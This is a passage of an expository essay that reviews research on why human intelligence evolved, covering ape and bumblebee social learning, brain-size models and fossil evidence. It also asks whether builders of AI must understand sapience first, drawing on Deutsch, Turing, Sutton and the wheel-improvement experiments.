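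Chimpanzees understand much of what others want. They wait for a person who is trying to give them food and failing, but give up on one who is unwilling. But Tomasello argues that they rarely treat a goal as shared with a partner. In experiments that Laland and Seed review, five-year-olds who worked together for rewards continued until each child had one, while apes left the joint task as soon as they received their own. Children as young as 12 months point to things to help other people. Other apes do not seem to do this, or to understand when a person does it for them.

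Shared intentionality could make copying more accurate because a child who assumes an adult is trying to inform her will pay attention to the right part of a demonstration. It might also help children learn that minds differ. A toddler and a parent looking at the same toy often want or know different things, and Tomasello thinks repeated experience of this teaches the child to distinguish the two points of view.

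Even if Tomasello is right about this mechanism, he still needs to explain why only human ancestors evolved it. Cooperative hunting and foraging are plausible explanations, since partners who shared the work and the food would have done better than partners who quarrelled. It is also unclear whether people cooperate because they evolved a concern for others or because language and upbringing combine more basic abilities.

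### Chimpanzees and bumblebees that learned from others

Many species have traditions, but some researchers have argued that other animals, unlike people, copy only what they could have invented by themselves. On this view, a group of chimpanzees might all crack nuts because one animal's activity drew the others to the nuts and stones, and each then worked out the technique alone. If so, no animal tradition could grow beyond what a single animal can discover. Two experiments published in 2024 tested this limit.

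*Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at a sanctuary in Zambia, where researchers put a puzzle box in the enclosures of two groups of chimpanzees. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer against a spring, hold it open, drop the ball into a hole and let the drawer close. None of the 66 chimpanzees managed this in three months, although many tried. The researchers then trained one female in each group and let the others watch. Over the next two months, 14 more chimpanzees learned to work the box.

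The order in which the chimpanzees learned matched how often they had watched a success. The researchers estimated that a chimpanzee that had seen ten successes would learn at least 5.6 times as fast as a similar one that had seen none. But one chimpanzee solved the box after watching nine successes from close by, while another watched 406 and never solved it. The experiment did not establish whether the learners copied the actions or only noticed which objects mattered and worked out the rest.

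In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) gave bees a box containing sugar water. To reach it, a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way and then push a red one. Bees in three colonies had access to closed boxes for 36 or 72 hours, and none opened one. Even the bees trained as demonstrators did not learn the first step until the researchers temporarily rewarded it. But five of 15 untrained bees learned the whole sequence by foraging with a demonstrator, without ever receiving a reward for the first step.

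All five bees that learned the task had demonstrators that squeezed past both tabs in one continuous movement. None of the five bees whose demonstrators pushed the tabs separately learned it. A bee that closely followed a squeezing demonstrator made much the same movement and then found sugar, so it could have learned by simple association, without understanding or deliberately imitating anything.

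These experiments are strong evidence that people are not the only animals that can learn from others what they could not discover alone. Some chimpanzee or bee might eventually have solved its box without help, but the researchers gave them ample opportunity. But the experiments do not show animals accumulating culture, because people designed the solutions and trained the first demonstrators. No animal improved on a technique and passed the improvement on.

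There is some evidence of cumulative culture in other animals. Bridges and colleagues describe an experiment in which pairs of homing pigeons found more efficient routes when researchers kept replacing one of the birds with a newcomer. This counts as cumulative culture only by a loose definition, because one pigeon could in principle have found the final route alone. Apes seem to have trouble with toolmaking skills that mattered in human evolution. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools* reports that four chimpanzees at one sanctuary did not learn to make stone flakes from human demonstrations, although four animals are too few to show what the species can do.

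The difference between people and other animals may be one of degree. In the simulation by Muthukrishna and colleagues, cumulative culture appeared only when copying was very accurate, so a species that copies fairly well might accumulate almost no culture until its copying improves slightly. The chimpanzee that watched 406 successes without learning fits this explanation.

### Recursion and mental programs

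Language is an obvious reason people transmit knowledge so well. Some researchers think that language, or something underlying it, also changed what people could think.

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued in 1957 that a sentence is a structure of phrases within phrases, not merely a chain of words. In "the dog that chased the cat ran away", the dog ran away, although "cat" is the noun next to "ran". Grammar sets no fixed limit on how many clauses a speaker can put inside one another, a property called recursion. In 2002 Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch proposed that recursion is the core of the human language faculty and that other animals lack it.

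Laland and Seed describe supporting evidence from tamarin monkeys, which noticed simple regularities in strings of sounds but not patterns in which one part of a string depended on a distant part. Bird and whale songs contain phrases and sub-phrases but show little sign of the nesting found in sentences. Laland and Seed think that animals do have simple forms of recursion, so humans and animals may differ in degree here too.

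Dehaene, Al Roumi and colleagues (2022), in *Symbols and mental programs*, extend the idea beyond language by proposing that people have several internal "languages" for domains such as geometry, music and mathematics, each of which combines a few symbols into short mental programs. In one experiment, a dot visited the eight corners of an octagon in various orders, and people had to reproduce the sequence. Eight locations are more than most people can hold in mind, and people made errors more than half the time with irregular sequences. They did much better when the dot traced a zigzag or two squares.

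People can remember a pattern as a mental program, a set of instructions for producing it. Two squares, for example, can be remembered as "repeat twice: repeat four times: turn 90 degrees" instead of as eight corners. This program is recursive because one repetition is inside another. The length of the shortest such program predicted how hard a sequence was to remember for preschoolers, educated adults, and Amazonian adults with little schooling. In related experiments, people processed regular shapes such as squares much more easily than irregular ones, while other primates showed no such effect.

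These results fit the proposal that human minds use symbols in a way that other primates' minds do not. They also fit Cantlon and Piantadosi's theory that greater information capacity lets people find patterns that other animals miss. Dehaene and colleagues propose a mechanism for human thought but do not explain why it evolved. They place this mechanism largely outside the brain's language areas, so language itself would not be its source.

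### What people with aphasia can do

Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) argue in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* that thought does not depend on language. Their strongest evidence comes from people with severe aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows a stroke or other brain damage. Some of these people can no longer properly use or understand words or grammar, yet they can solve mathematical problems, reason about causes, plan, find their way around and work out what someone else believes. If these abilities depended on words and grammar, the damage should have destroyed them too.

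Brain scans of healthy people support the same conclusion. A network of areas, mostly in the left hemisphere, is active when people understand or produce sentences, whether spoken, written or signed. It responds little when they do arithmetic or solve logical puzzles, which activate other networks. MIT News (2024) reports a further argument, based on features of languages that help a listener recover the meaning despite noise or a lapse of attention. Those features would be irrelevant if language had mainly served private thought.

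*Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, Watumull's reply to their article, argues that language creates thoughts and does not merely express them. Anyone who takes this view has to explain how a person without usable grammar can still reason. One possible answer is that the ability to combine symbols survives in other parts of the brain. That would bring the view close to Dehaene's, but it would also mean that ordinary language is not necessary for thought.

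Nearly all these people with aphasia had used language for decades before they lost it, so their cases show that a mature mind can reason without language, but not that a child could develop such a mind without it. In 2009 Pyers and Senghas reported on deaf adults in Nicaragua who had learned a new sign language when it still had few signs for mental states. They did poorly at predicting what a person with a false belief would do, but improved after they learned signs such as "know" and "think". Language may therefore help people develop an ability that they can later use without it.

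Language could also have mattered a great deal without being the medium of thought. Fedorenko and colleagues call it a powerful tool for transmitting cultural knowledge, and the cultural hypothesis depends on such transmission. By speaking, a teacher can correct a learner's mistake, describe a danger that is not present or explain the reason for a step that someone who only watched might leave out.

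### Intelligence outside the single brain

If the cultural account is right, much of human intelligence lies in what people learn from others. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, compare a community to a "collective brain" whose members share and recombine ideas. They accept that human brains grew, but think that most of the extra neurons served to learn from others and pass knowledge on rather than to solve problems alone. Culture supplies methods of thinking as well as facts. A person who has learned to count and use fractions can solve problems that an equally capable person without those skills could not.

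Several people often make the same invention independently, as happened with calculus, the telephone and the theory of natural selection. This is easier to explain if the necessary ideas were already circulating than if each invention depended on one exceptional mind. A study of American patents from 1880 to 1940 also found that people with the same surname patented more inventions when they lived in counties with more diverse populations. This evidence shows that a person's inventiveness depends partly on their community, but it is much less useful for explaining what enlarged the brain two million years ago.

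Culture cannot be the whole explanation, because apes raised by people do not become sapient. Someone trying to build a sapient machine would need both a culture and a learner that can absorb it. Much of human culture is already written down, and developers train language models on that writing. The cultural hypothesis explains why a capable learner would benefit from culture, but not how to build such a learner.

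## Why the evidence has not settled the cause

Group life, difficult foraging and culture all have evidence in their favour, and no study has ruled out any of them as the selection pressure behind the large human brain. One reason is that human sapience arose only once, and nobody can rerun human evolution with smaller groups or without stone tools to see what would change.

Biologists usually look for causes like this by comparing species. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles point out that this may not help, because whatever enlarged the brains of monkeys or crows need not be what enlarged ours. Humans are a single case, and some researchers have concluded that they will never be able to explain why human brains grew.

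### Proposed causes that occur together

A monkey in a large group has more relationships to manage, more competitors for food, and more companions to copy, and it often has to travel further to eat. If species that live in large groups have large brains, any of these could be the reason.

Studies within a species have the same difficulty. Dunbar and Shultz, in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, describe a study of six female baboons in which those that came closest to an ideal diet as yearlings lived longer and had more young. In other studies, females with more social partners did too. Natural selection could therefore have favoured skill at foraging, skill with companions, or both. Humans do not help separate the hypotheses because they fit all of them. They have the largest brains of any primate, along with very large societies, the most varied ways of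 getting food and by far the most culture.

A correlation between brain size and diet or group size also does not show which changed first. Researchers can sometimes work out the order from a family tree of species, but Dunbar and Shultz note that brains and behaviour may have evolved too closely together for this to work.

### Causes, constraints and consequences

Some of the proposed explanations do not really compete. Dunbar and Shultz sort them by the part each factor played in brain growth.

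| Role | What it explains | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Why a larger brain helped animals survive or reproduce | Holding a group together, finding food by skill |
| Constraint | What had to change before a larger brain was possible | A richer diet, a longer period of parental care, a mutation that lets the brain grow |
| Consequence | What a large brain made possible afterwards | Technical inventions, in Dunbar and Shultz's view |

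A gene that adds neurons, for example, is compatible with any of the proposed selection pressures. Accounts compete when they name different causes, as the social brain and ecological intelligence hypotheses do.

Dunbar and Shultz argue that many studies compare factors with different roles. In 2014, for instance, MacLean and colleagues tested whether self-control or group size better predicted brain size. Self-control is something a brain does, and it may be how an animal copes with living in a group. If so, a close link between self-control and brain size would not be evidence against group life as the cause of brain size.

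The classification does not show which role a factor played, though. A supporter of the ecological hypothesis could call skilled foraging the cause and large groups a consequence. To defend their own choice, Dunbar and Shultz list six facts that a good explanation should cover, and find that only the social brain hypothesis covers all six. But three of those facts are about group size or social bonds, which gives that hypothesis a considerable advantage. They also object to explanations that apply only to humans, such as one by Moll and Tomasello based on human cooperation. That objection is reasonable for a theory of primate brains in general, but weaker for a theory of sapience, because only one primate has it.

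A cause can also start a change without keeping it going. Ben‐Dor and Barkai (2026), in *Through Time and Across Traits*, give the example of the spread of grassland in Africa. It might have pushed human ancestors into a new way of life, but the pressure would have ended once they had adapted, and human brains kept growing for most of the past two million years. They therefore look for a problem that gets harder as a species gets better at solving it. They propose hunting, because people killed off the largest animals and then had to become more efficient at catching smaller ones. This requirement rules out some explanations, but most of the main ones meet it, including ever cleverer rivals and a growing stock of culture.

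### Two regions of the prefrontal cortex

If social life and foraging enlarged different parts of the brain, measuring those parts separately might reveal the effect of each. Bouret, Paradis and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions to social and foraging*, using scans of 31 brains from 16 primate species. They measured the frontal pole, which helps people reflect on their own thoughts and probably on other people's, and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which helps them plan and keep information in mind. They used population density as a rough measure of social demands and the distance a species travels each day as a measure of foraging demands.

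Both measures predicted the size of the frontal pole about equally well, with standardised effects of 0.38 for density and 0.36 for distance. For the dorsolateral region, the effect was 0.35 for distance and 0.30 for density, but the density effect was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.067). Bouret and colleagues conclude that both kinds of demand shaped the prefrontal cortex, and that social demands mattered more for the frontal pole.

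The evidence for a difference between the regions is weak. The gap between 0.38 and 0.30 is about half the standard error of either figure. The volumes of the two regions and of the whole brain were almost perfectly correlated (*r* = 0.99), and the effects of density and distance disappeared when the researchers included whole-brain volume in the analysis. Population density is also a crude measure of social life, since it does not measure how complicated the animals' relationships are.

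### What fossil skulls record

Fossils at least come from the human lineage, but skulls show little about thought, and other remains provide only part of the missing evidence. Ben‐Dor and Barkai note that archaeologists have no accepted measure of how much ancient people cooperated, and that only a few fossils show how quickly children matured.

Stone tools are easier to measure, but different measures give different dates for when technology advanced. The length of cutting edge that toolmakers got from a given weight of stone rose sharply up to the Middle Palaeolithic, the age of the Neanderthals, and then levelled off. The number of steps needed to make a tool hardly changed until about 600,000 years ago, and then rose. So whether technology and brains seem to have advanced together depends on which measure a researcher uses.

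Fossil skulls can show how brain size increased. The average for the human family could have risen because brains grew within each species, or because large-brained species replaced small-brained ones that died out. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) analysed the skull capacities of 285 fossil individuals. It repeated the analysis with 1,000 versions of the data and the family tree to allow for uncertain dates, body sizes and family relationships. It found that brains grew over time within species, and faster in later species. After allowing for body size, it found no separate trend from one species to the next.

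This counts against the idea that brains grew mainly in bursts when new species appeared. The acceleration also fits the idea that larger brains created conditions that favoured still larger ones. But Püschel and colleagues point out that social life, culture, technology or language could each have formed such a feedback loop with brain size. The growth may also have been uneven. Ben‐Dor and Barkai cite work by Du and colleagues, who also found that most of the increase occurred within lineages, but that at a finer scale it consisted of periods of growth and periods of little change.

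There may have been no steady selection pressure. *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo* (Hubbe and Harvati, 2026) compared 63 fossil skulls and 24 recent ones with the patterns that six evolutionary processes would produce. For the main change in braincase shape on the line leading to modern humans, random change received 96% of the statistical support and steady selection less than 4%. For braincase size, the best-supported process was stasis, in which a trait fluctuates around a stable average.

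These figures reflect how little data there is. Hubbe and Harvati divided the human line into six groups, which gives only five steps between them. If each step were equally likely to go up or down, all five would go up about once in 32 tries, so even an unbroken rise would be weak evidence of selection. The method also penalises complexity, and steady selection is a more complex explanation than random change. Before that penalty, steady selection fitted the main changes in shape slightly better. The study shows that these skulls cannot establish steady selection, but it does not rule it out.

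Hubbe and Harvati suggest that brains may have grown when a limit on their size was lifted, perhaps because cooking and meat supplied more energy. *Evolving a Field* describes another alternative, from Antón and Kuzawa, in which bodies' ability to develop differently under new conditions played an important part.

### A model that predicts brain size in kilograms

In *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (2018), González-Forero and Gardner calculated how large a brain should evolve under given conditions, rather than looking for correlations.

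Their model follows a female through life. At each age she has a certain amount of energy, which she uses to maintain her body and to grow three kinds of tissue: brain, reproductive tissue and everything else. A kilogram of brain takes about 313 megajoules a year to maintain, ten times as much as a kilogram of most other tissue. In return, the brain learns and stores skills that help her get more energy. If her skill has levelled off by adulthood, its amount is

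skill = (*s* × *B* × *M*) / *K*

where *s* is the share of the brain's energy that goes to skills, *B* is the yearly energy cost of a kilogram of brain, *M* is the brain's mass and *K* is the yearly energy cost of storing a terabyte of skill. For a human-sized brain this gives (0.5 × 313 × 1.276) / 50, or about 4 terabytes.

She uses her skills on four kinds of challenge:

- ecological challenges, such as finding food alone
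- cooperative challenges, such as finding food with a partner
- competition with another individual
- competition between groups, in which she and a partner face another pair

The researchers set the share of each challenge, and the model calculates which way of dividing energy between tissues would evolve and the resulting mass of the brain and body at every age. Of the mixtures they tried, the best match to modern women was 60% ecological, 30% cooperative and 10% competition between groups, with no competition between individuals. It gave an adult brain of 1.28 kilograms, close to the observed 1.31.

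These percentages are the shares of each kind of challenge a person faces, not how much each kind enlarged the brain. With ecological challenges alone, the model produces a brain and body of Neanderthal size, larger than ours. Adding cooperation makes the brain smaller, because someone who can rely on a partner's skill needs less of her own. Competition between groups has a similar effect because it also involves a partner.

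In the model, competition between individuals could enlarge the brain, but it left bodies too small. When competition was frequent, rivals could become so hard to beat that growing a large brain was no longer worthwhile, and females reproduced early instead. This is a problem for Humphrey's idea that ever cleverer rivals drove intelligence upwards, but much less of one for Dunbar's hypothesis, in which groups protect their members from predators. The model cannot capture that protection because it gives everyone the same chance of survival at every age.

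In González-Forero and Gardner's model, human-sized brains evolved only when additional skill remained useful to individuals who already had a lot of it. They suggest culture as a reason, because people with skilled neighbours can keep improving. But the model includes no teaching or copying, so the role of culture is an interpretation of the result.

In *Sizing up human brain evolution*, a commentary published with the study, McElreath welcomed the method. He compared the usual studies to trying to understand racing cars by correlating engine size with weight and shape, whereas an engineer would use physical laws to work out which combination performs best. He also valued the model's precise predictions, because when one fails, researchers can look for the faulty assumption. His main reservations were that the model leaves out culture and that some results depend on details, such as exactly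 how skill improves reproduction. The model also needs measurements of how fast people's skills grow with age, and few exist.

The close match to human brain size is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers chose the four shares to match just two numbers, adult brain mass and adult body mass. The shares must add up to 100%, so three of them can vary freely. The researchers had also adjusted several other values by hand until growth during childhood looked roughly right. The failures are more informative, because many mixtures of challenges could not produce a human-sized brain.

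### From cause to by-product

In 2024, González-Forero used the same rules about energy with a new method that follows evolution step by step instead of calculating only its end point. In the model, brains grew from about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms. As in the earlier work, this required difficult ecological challenges and learning that kept bringing benefits, possibly because of culture. But González-Forero found no direct selection for larger brains, only for the number of mature ovarian follicles, the structures that release eggs.

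Brains grew in the model because it links brain size to fertility. A mutation that directs more energy to a girl's brain can make her a more skilled adult, who gets more food and can grow more ovarian follicles. Selection favours the extra follicles, and the larger brain spreads with them. Under other conditions the link can reverse. When the model's ancestors had small bodies, the mixture of challenges that best fits modern humans made the brain shrink to nothing.

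Much of this apparent reversal follows from how the model defines direct selection. Survival is constant and fertility depends only on follicles, so no other trait could have been under direct selection. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles concede that the point is "perhaps trivial in hindsight". When biologists say that natural selection favoured large brains, they usually mean that cleverer people got more food and raised more children. This also happens in the model, at least early on. The model's more surprising result is that by the time brains reached human size, slightly smaller ones would have been better for reproduction, but the way genes affect growth kept them from evolving.

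An earlier study concluded that selection for brain size must have driven the brain's expansion, but it assumed that selection on traits other than brain and body size did not matter. Its answer and the later one both depend heavily on which traits the researchers allowed selection to act on.

González-Forero and Gómez-Robles cite genetic evidence for a link between the brain and fertility, including a large overlap between the genes active in the brain and those active in the testes. This evidence fits the general idea of a by-product, but it is poor evidence for this particular model, because the model attributes the link to how a growing body obtains and uses energy, not to genes that act directly on both organs.

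### Choosing between models

In 2025, González-Forero and Gómez-Robles proposed a way to test such explanations against one another, using methods that already help physicists and climate scientists study events they cannot repeat:

1. Collect data on brain and body size in fossil adults, and on how children of each species grew.
2. Turn each hypothesis into a model that predicts those sizes.
3. Compare the predictions with the data.
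4. Use statistics to keep the models that explain the data best.

Data on children matter because two models might predict the same adult brain but different childhoods. The work has also become practical because a run now takes about four minutes, compared with roughly three days using the older method. The hundreds of thousands of runs required could therefore take months instead of about 800 years.

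Researchers have so far compared only one model with the fossils, and only informally. It ends with about the right adult brain and body sizes for six species of *Homo*, but the way it reaches them often doesn't match the fossil record. In the model, Neanderthal brains reach full size within about 1.1 million years of a small-brained ancestor, far earlier than the fossils show. The brain of *Homo habilis*, an early species, varies between 400 and almost 1,000 grams before its size stabilises, while the known skulls have volumes of about 500 to 800 cubic centimetres.

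No rival model is ready for a fair comparison. The cultural brain simulation by Muthukrishna and colleagues, for instance, measures brain size in arbitrary units. Even once rivals are ready, several might fit the evidence equally well. Comparing models can also only identify the best of those already built, which could still be wrong.

Researchers could use more fossils of children to test the existing model's prediction that brains reached adult size at two or three years in *Homo habilis*, seven or eight in *Homo erectus* and after twelve in Neanderthals and modern humans. Measurements of how foragers' skills improve with age, with and without teaching, would show whether culture keeps learning worthwhile. Testing the social brain hypothesis requires a model in which groups protect people from predators, to see whether that protection predicts human brain size better than foraging does.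 Evidence about how ancient people spent their time will be harder to find. The 2018 results imply that modern humans faced 40% of their challenges with a partner and Neanderthals only 20%, but González-Forero and Gómez-Robles know of no data that could check this.

### From brain size to sapience

A model that passed all these tests would explain why a large brain was worth the energy it used, but not why that brain could learn a language or reason about causes. In González-Forero's models, skill is a quantity of information that rises with brain mass, so they do not distinguish four terabytes of fruit-tree locations from four terabytes of grammar rules.

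Larger brains also do not always accompany greater achievement in the human record. Neanderthals had slightly larger brains than modern people, so they have more skill in the model, but this does not show that they were better at reasoning. According to González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, human brains have become somewhat smaller within the past 10,000 years, the period in which people developed farming, writing and computers.

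An explanation of sapience must therefore also describe a mechanism. Researchers can test theories of mechanism, such as Cantlon and Piantadosi's theory of information capacity or Dehaene's theory of mental programs, on living people and animals.

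## Whether makers must understand what they make

People often learn to make something before they can explain how it works. Bakers used yeast for thousands of years without knowing that it was alive, and farmers bred better sheep before anyone had heard of genes. Anyone who thinks builders must understand sapience before they can recreate it therefore has to explain why sapience is different.

### The case for understanding first

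The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, has no doubt that a machine could be sapient. He reasons that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can in principle simulate any physical process, and a brain is a physical process, so a suitable program must exist. But in his 2012 essay *Creative blocks*, which the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in shortened form, he argues that nobody can write this program without a breakthrough in philosophy.

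Deutsch thinks that people are the only animals that can create new explanations. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people learn by guessing and then criticising their guesses, not by extracting ideas from experience. Deutsch therefore thinks that a machine meant to turn experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas rests on a false theory of knowledge. He compares work on such machines to treating infections by balancing the body's humours.

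His argument also raises a problem about testing. A chess programmer can write down the rules and what counts as winning, but anyone who could write down what a new scientific explanation should say would already have the explanation. A builder with no theory of creativity might therefore be unable to design it or to recognise a step towards it. Better chess programs and chatbots might bring a creative machine no closer. According to Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and AI*, Deutsch made this point in a talk, saying that progress in AI is not progress in artificial general intelligence.

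Judging an explanation is often much easier than finding one. A doctor who could not have thought of a new theory of a disease can still check whether it predicts who falls ill. Popper's account of knowledge depends on this, since criticism lets people discard worse ideas before they know the right one. If scientists can improve theories this way, builders might be able to improve machines the same way.

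Deutsch also considers it plausible that builders lack only a single idea. He argues that humans can create explanations and apes can't, so the information needed for this ability must lie in the few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. But a small genetic change can also enlarge something that already works, as the human gene that adds neurons to a marmoset's cortex does. If the human ability arose that way, there may be no separate idea to find. Deutsch's statement that the field had made no progress in six decades predates large language models.

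*Why Brains Beat AI*, an essay by a writer who disclaims any expertise in AI engineering, follows Joseph Henrich in attributing human innovation mainly to people learning from one another. It suggests that AI may be unable to innovate as people do until someone understands how this social learning works. But *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* recounts Henrich's example of people who prepare manioc, a root that can be poisonous, by following steps whose purposes they don't know. If he is right, culture has improved many techniques without anyone understanding them, let alone understanding social learning. His theory gives a reason to build machines that learn from others, but it doesn't imply that their builders must first understand how people do it.

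### Building a learner

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed a way around the problem at the start of the field. He guessed that a program that could pass for a person in a written conversation would need about a billion binary digits. At his own rate of about a thousand digits a day, sixty people working for fifty years would produce 60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000, or roughly 1.1 billion, if they discarded nothing.

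Turing suggested writing a program that resembled a child's mind instead, and then educating it. The builder would teach one such machine, see how well it learned, and try another design. He compared this to evolution, with changes to the design as mutations and the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can choose a change that is likely to fix it. Understanding speeds up the search, but the search can begin without it. He thought the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

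Turing saw that rewards and punishments alone would teach a machine very little. Twenty judgments of "good" or "bad" can distinguish at most 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, possibilities, far fewer than the number of possible programs. The machine would therefore also need a richer source of information, such as language. Turing hoped that the child's mind would be like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank pages. This was probably too optimistic, since apes raised by people do not become sapient. But his method did not depend on that hope, because it was meant to find a good learner by experiment.

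Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that the history of AI supports this approach. He says researchers who built their own understanding of a task into programs repeatedly lost to those who relied on general methods and more computing power. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 mainly searched through enormous numbers of moves, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Go followed the same pattern some 20 years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs based on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are too complex to write down, so builders should supply methods of search and learning that can find those contents.

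These cases are good evidence that a builder need not understand what a finished system knows. They don't show that builders need no understanding at all, because somebody had to invent the methods of search and learning. Sutton acknowledges that modern vision networks still have convolution built in, so they apply the same small filter across the whole image. This works because an object looks much the same wherever it appears, which the designers understood. Every case also had a clear measure of success, such as winning a game or recognising a word correctly.

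The AI researcher Steven Byrnes similarly separates the rules by which a brain learns from the things it learns and from its inborn reactions, and thinks that a builder mainly needs the rules. One of his examples is a small group of nerve cells that produces a rhythm in crabs and lobsters. Neuroscientists have found it extremely hard to explain how these cells do this, but a programmer can produce a rhythm with a single line of code. He expects that the neocortex also has a messy biological mechanism but does a job people can describe, which is to learn patterns, make predictions and choose actions that bring rewards.

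Byrnes therefore accepts a weaker version of the understanding requirement, in which the builder must know what the learning process does but can ignore most of how cells carry it out. He admits that his confidence is partly a gut feeling, and that many neuroscientists expect understanding the brain to take centuries. Part of the disagreement is about the goal, since a neuroscientist may want to explain every cell's behaviour and an engineer only wants a program that learns as well as a brain does.

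### A wheel that got faster

In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues tested whether people can improve a device without coming to understand it. They gave 140 students in Lille a wheel with four spokes and asked them to make it roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. Each spoke carried a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, which allowed 20,736 arrangements.

The students worked one after another in chains of five. Each had five tries, and everyone except the first in a chain saw the previous student's last two arrangements and how fast the wheel had rolled with each. Weights close to the axle make the wheel easier to spin, while extra weight at the top and front gives it a stronger start, so the fastest design is a compromise between the two. After their five tries, the students predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs.

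The average speed on the last try rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first student in a chain to 145.7 for the fifth. The highest possible speed was about 154. But the first students got an average of 4.6 of the ten predictions right, and the fifth students got 4.5. Choosing at random among the three possible answers would give an average of 3.3.

In half of the chains, students also passed on a written theory of how the wheel worked. The theories did not make the wheels improve faster. Only six of the 56 students who inherited a theory got one that covered both properties. Those who inherited a theory about one property understood that property better but the other worse, and they tried a narrower range of designs. A partly correct explanation can therefore hold back a search by making people overlook other possibilities.

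The students must have had some idea of where to look, though, because a chain made only 25 tries among more than 20,000 arrangements. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, the anthropologist Olivier Morin points out that they avoided changes that would have reduced both acceleration and speed, and that imperfect understanding is still understanding. Derex and Boyd, in *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, agree that reasoning can play a part. They claim only that a technology can improve without its users understanding it any better.

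François Osiurak, who holds that people improve tools by reasoning about their physical properties, noticed a flaw in the test. The third answer to each question was "no difference", and it was always wrong. Students who expected each answer to be right equally often would have chosen it about a third of the time, which could have hidden an improvement in their understanding. In *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021) repeated part of the experiment and found that understanding increased along with speed. They wrote two new 24-question tests without the misleading answer and added a comparison group that never used the wheel, as they explain in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*.

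A third version of the experiment, with 90 people in Gothenburg, suggests that the result depends heavily on how understanding is measured. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, found no link between a person's test score and the speed of their wheel. But the theories that people wrote improved over the first four positions in the chain, and people with faster wheels wrote better theories. The researchers argue that the original test measured the wrong skill, because participants had practised building wheels but were tested on comparing pictures of them.

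The original claim that understanding stayed flat is doubtful, but it doesn't follow that better understanding made the wheels faster. Someone who inherits a fast wheel starts with a good example to learn from, so the improvement may have produced the understanding. In all three versions, participants got close to the maximum speed with mostly incomplete theories, and they learned the result of every try.

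### Bows that their makers partly understand

ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) describes a study by Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood of bow making among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania. Harris and Wood lived among the Hadza for several months and interviewed 64 skilled bow makers aged 15 to 77 in five camps. More than 95% of Hadza men own a bow, and hunters use bows to get most of the meat the Hadza eat.

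The researchers asked each man how small changes would affect the arrow's speed or the bow's noise. For example, they asked whether the arrow would fly faster, slower or at the same speed if the bow were harder to pull, or if the string sat further from the wood. They compared the answers with engineering research. The bow makers understood some of the trade-offs but not others, and older men did no better than younger ones. Some features of the bows seemed to be chosen by custom rather than for the best performance.

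The study shows that people can make and pass on an excellent tool without fully understanding how it works. It reveals less about invention, because these men had all learned a design that already worked. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that knowing why a technique works becomes important when conditions change. If the usual wood ran out, a maker who knew what it contributed could look for a substitute, while one who knew only the recipe would have to start experimenting again.

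*Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of laboratory research on culture, reports that a technology can keep improving as long as people selectively copy successful solutions. To do this, they must be able to see which solutions succeed. A hunter can see where an arrow goes, but a medicine would be much harder to improve this way if most patients recovered without it.

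### Steam engines, sheep and aeroplanes

In 1712 Thomas Newcomen built a steam engine to pump water out of a mine. Steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and atmospheric pressure pushed a piston into the space the steam had left. People knew from experiments in the previous century that air has weight and can push hard against a vacuum, but they did not know what heat was or how much work an engine could get from it. Sadi Carnot published the first good analysis of the second question in 1824, and physicists established the laws of thermodynamics around 1850.

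By then engines had improved a great deal. Engineers could tell whether a change had helped by measuring how much water an engine lifted for each bushel of coal. Around 1770 John Smeaton built a small test engine and varied its parts one at a time. James Watt had meanwhile noticed that Newcomen's design wasted most of its steam reheating a cylinder that the cold water had just cooled, so he added a separate chamber for condensing the steam. To do this he had to know where the heat was going, but he didn't need to know what heat was. From 1811 mine engineers in Cornwall published monthly figures for one another's engines, and average efficiency roughly tripled over the next few decades.

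Selective breeding required even less theory. Robert Bakewell, an 18th-century English farmer, knew that offspring resemble their parents and that mating close relatives makes a trait more uniform, but nobody then knew how inheritance worked. Gregor Mendel published the basic rules in 1866, and biologists mostly overlooked them until 1900. Bakewell hired out his rams to other farmers, which let him compare their lambs in many flocks. He had to wait a year or more for the results, but they showed him the quality of the lambs, which was what he wanted to improve.

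But Bakewell started with living sheep and changed their proportions. Nobody has bred a sheep from anything but a similar animal. Breeding is therefore a better comparison for improving a machine that already learns than for building one in the first place.

The Wright brothers had to build something that did not yet exist. They used an established formula for lift:

lift = *k* × *S* × *V*<sup>2</sup> × *C*

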